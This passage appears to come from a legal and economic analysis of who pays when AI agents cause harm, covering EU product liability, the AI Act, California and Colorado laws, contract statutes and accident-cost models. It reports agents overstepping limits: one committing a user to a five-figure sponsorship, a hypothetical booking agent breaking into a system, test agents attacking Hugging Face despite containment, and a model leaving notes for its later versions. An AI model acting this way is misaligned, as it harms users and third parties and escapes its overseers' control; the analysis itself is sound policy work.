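*Acting with AI* (June 2026) tries to fit cases like these into existing law by asking how the human and the agent divided the planning. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people make and carry out plans together, though it doesn't treat AI systems as real partners with intentions. It uses the comparison to find where the agent departed from the plan the user had approved, and then applies the rule that courts already use for a similar relationship between humans.

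| Interaction | Who plans | Existing legal rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The human controls each step | Product defects and warnings | The maker is liable if the tool or its warnings were defective |
| Joint planning, with the human setting the goal | The agent chooses the steps | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer is liable for harmful steps that the user neither controlled nor knowingly approved |
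| Joint planning, with the agent giving advice | The human carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Fault depends on whether the human could check the advice and did so |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | An employee's "frolic", then strict product liability | The user is not liable, and the developer is |

One of its four worked cases comes from a New York Times report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

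Under the framework, this is joint planning, because the sponsorship was a way of getting Heyneman to Davos. He set the goal and the agent chose the means. A general request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment, so the companies that let the agent make financial commitments without capping its spending or making it ask for approval could be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given it general authority to sign contracts or make payments, he would share the fault.

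The result is the same in Alice's case. A court would use the agent's records to determine whether a human set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without approval. The agent needed Alice's details to book the class and broke in to get them, so the break-in was an unauthorised step towards her goal rather than drift. Alice would not be responsible for the break-in unless she had controlled or approved it.

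The framework protects users like Alice from liability for decisions they never saw. Software treated as a contractor couldn't pay the victim, so the framework puts the companies behind it in the contractor's place. That step is the weakest part of the argument, because contractor law excuses the client but doesn't make whoever trained or equipped the contractor liable for everything he does. A court would still need a separate reason, such as a design defect, to hold Y or the developer liable.

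The framework also does little to divide the loss between the developer and the deployer, which is often the most valuable question in the case. At Hugging Face, it hardly matters whether the agents were pursuing OpenAI's goal or had drifted from it, because OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer.

### Proving what the agent did

That framework depends on a log, a timed record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. The company that keeps the log is often the one that might be liable. *Acting with AI* recommends that courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and either allow a jury to infer that the missing records would have hurt the company or require the company to prove it was not at fault. Courts already use similar penalties when a party destroys evidence.

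Even a state can struggle to get the records. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and he complains that the company mostly sent public information, blog posts and redacted documents. State attorneys general have also told OpenAI to preserve internal communications, records of earlier intrusions, and evidence of any incident in which a model left notes for later versions of itself, according to Fox Business. Z, as a private claimant with a million-dollar loss, would be much less able to sustain such a dispute.

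Some members of IMDA's group thought that a claimant could never find out what went wrong inside a trained model. Experts can read ordinary program code, but a model's behaviour also depends on the amount and quality of its training data, and there is no agreed standard for how much is enough. Other members replied that courts have always dealt with difficult evidence. Z can avoid much of the problem if it can show that Y's software had no enforced pause. Anyone can check that by examining the software, and Z would not need to explain why the model ignored Alice.

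The agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it broke in, even though it reads like a confession. A model produces this text in the same way as its other output, and IMDA's group warned that it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision. Y could fairly object if Z relied on it to prove that a better prompt would have made no difference.

The same text can be much stronger evidence that Y missed a warning. If the agent wrote that it was about to skip a required approval, a program reading its reasoning could have raised an alarm before the break-in, even if the agent's explanation was false. It therefore matters whether Y was looking for such warnings.

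Sometimes an accident is itself evidence of fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It generally applies when such accidents don't normally happen without negligence and the defendant was in control. The attack on Hugging Face is a good candidate for this doctrine, since OpenAI alone ran the test and had promised to keep its agents contained.

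Z has a harder case because several parties influenced the agent. Z could rely on *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court let him use the inference of negligence against all of them, so they had to explain what had happened. But they had all accepted responsibility for an unconscious patient, whereas Y and the developer had accepted no responsibility for Z. The inference is also weaker if agents sometimes break rules despite everybody's reasonable care, as IMDA's group believed. In some cases, EU law will help claimants further by presuming a defect.

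The evidence is hardest to find when agents from several companies work together. Suppose Alice's agent had passed the booking to a second company's agent, which used a third company's agent to fetch her details, and the third agent broke in to get them. No person chose that combination. Each company would have, at most, a record of its own part, and Alice would know only that she had asked her agent to book a class.

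The number of companies matters more than the number of agents. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but all of them belonged to OpenAI. With three companies involved, a court can't easily use the rule for component parts because, as Srinivasan points out, it assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Here the first agent chose its helpers as it worked. Srinivasan proposes a log of every handoff to show what instructions passed between the agents, but she adds that it would be useless unless each agent had a verified identity linking it to a company. Blycha and colleagues find the same gap in today's technical standards, which can show that an agent had permission to enter a system but not who is legally responsible for it.

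In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court required each of the two to prove that the shot wasn't his. Z could ask a court to treat the three companies the same way, but it would first have to show that all three had been careless, and the second company may only have passed on a request.

Srinivasan suggests lawmakers could presume that the developer of the main agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. Here that would be Company Y, which built the assistant Alice used. Y is the easiest company for Z to find, and it could have restricted which other agents its assistant could call. It would also have good reason to keep the logs, since it would need them to recover the money from the company whose agent broke in.

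## Which laws in force already settle part of the question?

Legislatures have settled some of these points, but each law covers only certain losses or kinds of dispute. The most ambitious is an EU directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026. In the United States, California has limited what defendants may blame on an AI system, Colorado has divided fault between companies in discrimination cases, and nearly every state has a statute on contracts that software makes.

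### When a defective agent injures someone in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024, Directive 2024/2853) requires EU member states to pass matching national laws. It replaces rules from 1985 that left the status of software uncertain. Software now counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information doesn't count as a product, much as Judge Conway excluded ideas and expressions from the product claims against Character.AI.

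Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. An agent is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and warnings cannot make up for a dangerous design. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, which according to the directive's preamble includes mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. By that reasoning, a deployer should expect users to approve some requests without reading them. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm it causes, so it would struggle to argue that nobody expected the agent to do what it did.

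Suppose Alice lives in Germany and her AI assistant controls her oven. The assistant turns the oven on while she sleeps and starts a fire that burns her neighbour and destroys his furniture, causing a loss of €100,000. The neighbour can sue Company Y, which sells the assistant under its own name. He can also sue the developer if a defect in its model made the assistant defective, unless the developer proves that the defect came from Y's design or instructions.

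If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or its authorised representative. If it has neither in the EU, the claimant can sue a business that stores and ships the product, though few sellers of software use one. A distributor is liable only if the claimant cannot identify any of these companies in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request.

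A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not change. Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the danger and the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. If the developer of an open-weight model predicted in its risk assessment that customers would remove the safety training, it may find it harder to argue that a customer who did so has become a manufacturer.

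The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If Y built an exempt model into its assistant, Y would be liable for the model's defects and the people who gave it away would not. A company that releases a model for free to attract paying customers is probably acting commercially.

### Who bears the user's share?

Suppose Alice had ignored a phone alert about the oven. An American jury might put 40% of the fault on her and 60% on the two companies. In a state with several liability, the companies would owe the neighbour €60,000 of his €100,000, and he would have to collect the rest from Alice. Under the directive, he can collect the full €100,000 from either company, because they are jointly and severally liable and a third party's carelessness does not reduce what they owe him. A company that pays can then seek contribution from the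 other, and perhaps from Alice, under national law.

If Alice herself is burned, the court can reduce or refuse her compensation because she was careless. The user's fault therefore affects only the user's own claim, so a stranger does not bear the share of a user who cannot pay.

Y cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes to an injured person, and national law cannot cap the amount. The companies can still divide the cost between themselves by contract, and a small software firm can have Y agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from it.

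The neighbour also gets help proving his claim. Once he has presented enough evidence to make it plausible, the court can order Y to disclose relevant records, if necessary in a form he can understand. The court presumes that the assistant was defective if Y fails to comply, if the assistant breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the fire. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, he needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely, without explaining how the model works. Y can try to rebut each presumption but must provide the evidence to do so.

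After the sale, Y is also liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as it can still update the assistant. Y can avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Finland has long excluded this defence and will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

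### Why the directive does not help Z

Only human beings can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The table shows how these limits apply to the break-in and some other cases, assuming a court finds the agent defective.

| Victim and loss | Claim under the directive? | Reason |
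|---|---|---|
| Z, for the longer outage | No | Z is a company |
| Strangers whose documents leaked | No | A leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| Strangers who lost money to identity thieves | No | The loss is purely financial |
| Alice, charged for a year of unwanted classes | No | The loss is purely financial |
| Alice, whose agent deletes her family photos | Yes | The data are private, though she may have no loss if she has a backup |
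| A freelancer whose agent deletes work files | No | People cannot claim for data they use professionally |
| PocketOS, for its deleted database | No | It is a company, and the data belonged to its business |
| The neighbour in the fire | Yes | He lost his health and private property |

So in the original break-in, almost nobody could recover under the EU's main law on defective software, except perhaps a stranger whom the leak made ill. The others would have to rely on national negligence law, contracts or the EU's data protection rules, all of which the directive leaves in place. The directive leaves the same gap for financial agents. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive will not change that, because a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

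The limits leave out the harms that an AI agent working on a computer is most likely to cause. They make sense for a law that grew out of cases about exploding bottles and faulty appliances, and they protect companies from unlimited claims.

Singapore's law gives victims even less protection. IMDA's group noted that the country's product liability rules apply only in narrow cases, such as consumer goods that breach safety standards, and do not cover losses from AI.

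### Which countries have passed the new rules?

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to 8 December, closing a one-day gap. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But the preamble treats a substantial modification through an update as a new release, so an agent released in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major upgrade.

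Member states have to pass their laws by 9 December, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

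A directive normally doesn't let one private party sue another until national law implements it. An Austrian in the neighbour's position would therefore have to rely on the older law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. He might also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

The national laws will differ even once they are finished. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumptions easier to obtain, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

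### What does a breach of the AI Act prove?

The EU's AI Act divides safety duties between companies but gives victims no right to compensation. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must manage the risks, document and test the system, build in automatic logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which in the Act means a business or professional that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which comes close to banning nominal supervision.

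A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a shop that buys a general assistant and uses it to reject job applicants can become the provider of a recruitment system without writing any code. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build on their models.

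Alice has no duties under the Act because her use is private, and an assistant that books classes is probably not high-risk. Most of the high-risk duties also do not apply yet. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an "omnibus" package of amendments delayed a core part of the Act.

Once these duties apply, a breach of mandatory safety requirements can trigger the presumption of a defect in a product claim. The directive's preamble includes the case of a product without the logging that the law requires. In a negligence claim, a breach can be evidence of carelessness. German law goes further, because section 823(2) of its Civil Code requires anyone who culpably breaches a law meant to protect others to compensate them, even for a purely financial loss if the law was meant to prevent such losses. This could help a company like Z, but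 only if the courts decide that the relevant duties in the AI Act are meant to protect individual victims.

### What would the withdrawn AI Liability Directive have added?

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Both companies and people could have claimed under it, and it would have covered any loss that national law compensates, so Z could have relied on it.

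Under its main rule, the court would have presumed that the missing safety test led to the agent's behaviour if Z proved that Y had carelessly skipped the test, that the omission was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent, and that the agent's behaviour caused the loss. For a system that was not high-risk, the court would have applied the presumption only if it considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The presumption could have allowed Z's claim to succeed over the skipped test that had a 40% chance of revealing the problem, because Y would have had to prove that the test would have made no difference.

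The proposal would also have protected private users such as Alice, applying the presumption to them only if they had materially interfered with the agent's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. For high-risk systems, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. But Z would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, and the proposal contained no rule for dividing the loss between Y and the developer.

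Without it, national courts decide these questions under their own rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) points out that recent incidents have also drawn attention to harm during testing, before commercial release. The product directive offers little help there because it applies to products that a company has put on the EU market or into service in the EU. OpenAI could argue that it had done neither with the test agents that attacked Hugging Face.

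### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the state Senate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opponents of the bill.

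If Z sues Y in California, the judge should not let Y's lawyer argue that Y bears no responsibility because nobody there ordered the break-in and the agent chose it by itself. Without the law, the lawyer could make that argument, and Z would lose if the jury accepted it. The lawyer can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected a booking assistant to attack a cloud provider, that a forced pause would not have caught the break-in, and that the developer deserves most of the fault because its model disregarded Alice's instruction.

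The law lets a defendant argue that it could not have predicted the harm, but not that the agent decided by itself. Both arguments rely on much the same evidence, so judges will have to tell juries what they may use it for. Z must still prove its case, and a company that took reasonable care has a good defense to a negligence claim without mentioning autonomy.

AB 316 has a more definite effect on who can share the blame. Y may point to another "person or entity", which does not include an AI system, so Y cannot ask the jury to assign the agent a share. The rule also applies to Alice because she "used" the agent. She cannot argue as a defense that it acted alone, but she can argue that she was asleep, had told it to ask her, and had no way to stop it.

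### Colorado divides fault in one kind of case

Colorado rewrote its AI law in 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which allocates liability between developers and deployers, but only in lawsuits over unlawful discrimination. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people in seven areas, including jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The attorney general enforces the law, which gives victims no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Victims must sue under existing anti-discrimination law.

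In such a lawsuit, the court assigns each company its share of the fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology as intended. The law does not expand joint and several liability, and it voids contracts that make one company pay for the other's own discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

Suppose an employer's screening software illegally rejects a candidate, who wins $200,000, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the software company and 40% on the employer. The software company's share is $120,000 and the employer's is $80,000, even if the employer had agreed by contract to cover all the software company's losses. If the employer had instead used a writing assistant to rank candidates, in breach of its supplier's terms, it would probably bear the whole $200,000.

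This is clearer than general tort law, but a supplier could benefit from the test of intended use by describing its product narrowly. Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* suggests a partial safeguard, since it describes the exempt uses as those the developer did not intend, advertise or contract for. A company that advertises its assistant for every office task will find it hard to argue that one of those tasks is exempt. The law would not help Z, because a break-in is not a discriminatory decision.

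### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is the statute that most often determines who pays for an AI agent's unwanted purchase. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published it in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without an individual's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but their comments allowed for software that might one day act autonomously.

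Alice therefore cannot avoid a contract for a year of gym classes merely by proving that she was asleep when her agent booked them. The gym must still show that the booking was legally hers, and she could reply that she had authorised only one class and told the agent to ask before buying anything else.

Section 10 lets people undo certain mistakes. Suppose Alice visits the gym's website herself, types 10 classes instead of 1, and gets no chance to correct the number before the software charges her. She can cancel if she promptly tells the gym about the error, follows its reasonable instructions for returning anything she received, and has not benefited from the purchase. The gym's terms cannot take this right away. If two parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, Section 10 also protects that party from a mistake the procedure would have caught.

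The right to cancel fits AI agents poorly because it covers an error that the individual made while dealing with another person's software. When Alice's own agent orders ten classes, she has made no typing error, and the agent may have confirmed the order when the gym's website asked. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which protects her less if the gym had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the contract stands, she must pay the gym and try to recover the money from Company Y.

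## Which division of liability prevents the most harm at the least cost?

Economists judge liability rules by their effect on behaviour, whereas the laws in force mostly determine who may sue and what they must prove. Economists add the cost of accidents to the cost of preventing them, and prefer the rule that makes the total smallest. By this standard, a precaution is wasteful if it costs more than the harm it avoids. Compensation is a separate aim, which an insurer or a public fund could serve as well as a defendant.

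### What is a precaution worth?

The Learned Hand test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been on board was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner was careless if the burden of preventing the accident (B) was less than its probability (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that scholars still debate whether this formula defines negligence.

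The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that if a court cannot work out the right precautions, it can put the loss on whoever could avoid it most cheaply and leave that party to find them. This is harder when several parties can each reduce the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, warns that in such cases any party not exposed to the loss will invest too little in safety. It argues that the person who approves an agent's last step is currently exposed, while the designer of the faulty memory component that caused the error is not.

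### One errand under four rules

Suppose an agent running an errand might cause a stranger a loss of 100. The figure is invented, and the example could involve a deployer instead of the developer.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| User only | 3 | 6% | 6 | 9 |
| Developer only | 2 | 5% | 5 | 7 |
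| Both | 5 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The stranger is safest if both the developer and the user take care, but the total cost is lowest if only the developer does. If the developer does nothing, the user's care is worthwhile because it costs 3 and reduces the expected loss by 4. Once the developer has taken care, the user's care reduces the expected loss by only 2.5, so it is no longer worth 3.

The next table shows what each party would do if it knew these figures, could pay its share and wanted only to keep its own costs down.

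| Rule | User | Developer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pays everything | Takes care, for 9 instead of 10 | Takes no care, because it pays nothing | 9 |
| Developer pays everything | Takes no care, because the user pays nothing | Takes care, for 7 instead of 10 | 7 |
| Fixed 50/50 split | Takes no care, for 2.50 instead of 4.25 | Takes care, for 4.50 instead of 5 | 7 |
| Fixed split, 67% user and 33% developer | Takes no care, for 6.70 instead of 7.02 | Takes no care, for 3.30 instead of 3.65 | 10 |

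The last rule uses the percentages from the Florida Autopilot verdict and produces the worst result, because neither party gains by taking care. The developer would spend 2 to reduce the expected loss by 5 but would save only 33% of that, or 1.65. The user would spend 3 and save 2.68. Each party pays the full cost of its own care but shares the benefit with the other. Neither has enough incentive to take care at any fixed user share between 60% and 75%.

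### Why a jury's percentages work differently

Under a fault rule, a jury sets the percentages after the accident, and a party that took reasonable care gets no share. A careful user therefore pays nothing, whereas under the fixed split that user pays 67% of every loss.

Suppose the court expects care only from the developer, which is the best option in the first table. A developer that skips the precaution is liable for the whole expected loss of 10, while one that spends 2 on it is liable for nothing. The developer therefore takes care, and the total cost is 7. However, the stranger bears the remaining expected loss of 5, which the developer would have paid under strict liability.

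If the court expected care from both parties, one that was careless while the other was careful would pay everything, so both would take care. In the formal model in *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021), the way a court divides the loss between two careless parties does not change how careful they are. Whether a driver is assigned 67% or 60% of the fault may therefore matter less for safety than whether a careful company could have expected to pay nothing.

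Dividing liability by fault encourages companies to be careful only if jurors distinguish careful companies from careless ones. If jurors gave users about two thirds of the blame whatever the companies had done, the split would in effect be fixed, and the companies would gain little by being careful.

Courts can also misjudge how much care is reasonable. A court might assess the user's precaution as if the developer had taken none, find that it saved 4 for a cost of 3, and require it. Both parties would then take care, at a total of 7.5. If the court instead overlooked the developer's precaution, perhaps because it was part of a training method that no expert had explained, and required care only from the user, the total would be 9. If it required care from nobody, the total would be 10. In this example, a mistake about the developer raises the total much more than a mistake about the user.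 A developer that cannot predict the standard may also spend too much on care, since falling slightly short could make it liable for the whole loss.

Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide what reasonable care was. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubts that judges could decide whether a driverless car's sensors should detect black ice, or how long its maker should test a new material. A maker that pays for every accident has a reason to take each worthwhile precaution, including those courts don't know about. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes strict liability as a workable option for AI harms where nobody can identify a fault, and one that may reduce litigation costs, though it says tort law has mostly favored fault-based liability.

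### How often people send agents on errands

Each extra errand adds some risk even if everybody is careful. Suppose an errand is worth 4 to the user. Under the fault rule, the careful developer adds its cost of 2 to the price, and the user accepts even though the errand costs society 7, including the stranger's expected loss. If the developer were strictly liable and charged by the errand, the price would be 7, and the user would probably make the booking herself.

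Shavell's general result is that only the party who bears the loss when everyone was careful has a reason to reduce it in ways courts don't check, such as using the product less or doing more research. A rule can give this incentive to the user, the developer or the victim, but no rule that only moves the loss between them gives it to all three.

Shavell applied this thinking to a future in which all cars drive themselves. If two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, the crash costs society $50,000. If each maker had to compensate the owner of the other car, it would recover the money from its own customers through a fee per mile. Each owner would pay for $25,000 of harm through the fee and be compensated for their own $25,000 loss. Without liability, each owner would bear their own loss. Strict liability would therefore make no difference to safety, because either way the owners would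 choose their cars and their mileage as if a crash cost only half as much.

He proposes that makers pay the damages to the state. Each owner would then bear both the fee and their own loss, $50,000 in all, and would buy insurance against it. He admits that the people in the crash would save money by hiding it, but he thinks this is manageable for driverless cars because their systems would record every accident.

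Shavell's argument has little force in Alice's case, because the loss fell on Z and not on Alice's side. He says that where victims and injurers are separate groups, ordinary strict liability, with a defence if the victim was careless, may work tolerably well. Payment to the state would make more sense if two companies' purchasing agents got stuck in a loop with each other that cost both companies money.

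### Should the maker pay when everyone was careful?

Guerra, Parisi and Pi designed a rule for machines that a human still supervises. A careless user pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the maker pays, even if the machine had no defect. In the break-in, the rule would make the companies pay Z its full $1,000,000 if Alice and Z had both taken reasonable care. It would fill the gap negligence law leaves when nobody was at fault. Parisi has since extended the idea beyond robots in *Liability or no liability?*.

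The rule gives users a reason to be careful and makers a reason to invest in safety. By itself, it does not discourage unnecessary use, but the maker can add a charge for each use equal to the liability it expects. A safer product would then be cheaper, so customers would choose it even if they knew nothing about its safety. The economists argue that makers can pass costs to users this way much more easily than users could pass costs to makers. A user who paid for accidents would struggle to charge the maker for hidden flaws.

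The maker would also have a reason to record what users do, because it could avoid liability by proving that a user was careless. These records would solve part of the evidence problem, but the maker would keep better records of users' mistakes than of its own.

In the model, the maker pays nothing if the user was negligent, and this does no harm because the threat of liability makes users careful. But real users approve most dangerous requests without noticing, according to Anthropic's test of its approval prompts. The maker would then escape liability for many accidents that a better design could have prevented. If Alice had been careless, she would owe Z $1,000,000 but pay only $50,000, and the companies would owe nothing. The maker should therefore remain liable for its own carelessness even when the user was careless too, which ordinary negligence and product law would allow.

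Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried their rule and that their results are theoretical. Their model treats the maker as a single company, so it cannot show how to divide a loss between a developer and a deployer.

### Prices, contracts and empty pockets

Contracts can sometimes correct a bad liability rule. In the worked example, the total is 9 if the user has to pay everything. A developer could offer a safer agent for an extra 2, reducing the user's expected loss to 5. The user's total would then be 7, so a well-informed user would accept. If bargaining were free and everybody knew the risks, the total would be the same whichever of the two the law made liable.

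Most buyers cannot tell how safe an agent is. Strangers like Z are not party to the contract, so it protects them only if the law already makes the user or the developer pay for their losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that is not liable for accidents and sells its model to competing firms that bear the safety costs. The developer still invests in safety, because a safer model is worth more to those firms. But this gives it a reason to prevent harm to strangers only if that harm costs the firms something.

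Duties placed on one company can also reduce another's safety effort. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models minimum safety standards, not damages, and finds that a weak standard that applies only to the downstream company can make the product less safe. The developer may do less because it expects the downstream company to make up the difference.

A liability rule also fails if the party it names has too little money. Suppose the user must pay for all the harm but owns only 30. An accident then costs the user 30 instead of 100, so care that costs 3 reduces the user's expected bill by only 1.20. The user therefore takes no care, and the total cost of care and expected harm rises from 9 to 10. In this example, liability gives only users who own more than 75 a financial reason to take care.

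Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harm Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied this problem for products in general. If users can pay, the best rule is to make them bear the harm they cause. If they cannot pay in full, the maker should pay the shortfall. In the worked example, the user would pay 30 and the developer 70. The developer would then take care, because that would cost it 5.50 instead of 7, and the total cost would return to 7. The rule is less accurate when customers differ. If the people who want the product most are also the most dangerous, no single price is right for both them and careful customers.

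This supports holding the companies jointly liable for a user's unpaid share. Bublick objected to several liability because it leaves an innocent victim with the shortfall. Hay and Spier focus on prevention, arguing that a company that pays for its poorest customers' accidents has a reason to make its product safe in their hands.

### Can insurance fill the gap?

Compulsory insurance would give Z someone to collect from, and a premium that rose with the risk would restore some of the user's incentive to be careful. However, insurance also protects the insured from the consequences of their own carelessness (moral hazard). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when pressure from the insurer, such as audits and refusals to cover bad risks, outweighs this effect. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic harm to strangers,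 because ordinary customers do little to punish a company for such harm.

Most insurers are not yet ready to cover AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing cover is "silent", meaning it is included, unpriced, in cyber or general liability policies that never mention AI. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. They also fear that one flaw could lead to claims from many customers at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The report predicts that explicit cover could be worth billions by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such cover.

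Using figures from mid-2025, Trout also concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion judgment, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. He was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because they believe winning the AI race matters far more. His argument is a reason to doubt any rule that relies only on the threat of damages.

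### Harms too large for anyone to pay

No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic or a collapse of the power grid, so liability for such a disaster threatens a developer with nothing worse than bankruptcy. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks such disasters account for most of the expected harm from AI. He proposes that courts charge developers for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where the victims can still collect.

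Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10 chance of an accident costing $50 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $5 million from the accident and $100 million from the disaster. If the developer could never pay for the disaster, ordinary damages would reflect almost none of that $100 million. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened. Since that accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, this would raise the developer's expected cost by $100 million, and the developer would face the full risk when deciding whether to release the model.

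Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes two other parts of the plan: strict liability, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil bases strict liability on an old rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He thinks building the most advanced AI systems belongs in the same category. An assistant that books fitness classes fits that category less easily, so the rule might not help Z much.

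American law would have to change to allow such awards. The punitive award in the illustration is 20 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court has said few awards of ten times or more are constitutional. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, but Weil would impose them for risk alone. A 1 in 100,000 chance would be extremely hard to estimate, and an estimate ten times too high would add $9 billion to the award.

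Developers could also avoid punitive damages by preventing the small accidents and leaving the large risk untouched. Weil concedes that this could remove the warning signs that precede a disaster. He would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. That restriction makes the proposal safer, but it requires the court to answer one more technical question.

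### Innovation, unlimited claims and careless users

Critics object that making developers pay for harm will discourage useful products. Developers do not receive all the benefits their inventions bring to others, so they might build too little if they paid for all the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) add that legal expenses in the American product liability system exceed a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim. They think product liability is often not worth the cost for products that market forces and regulation already make safe.

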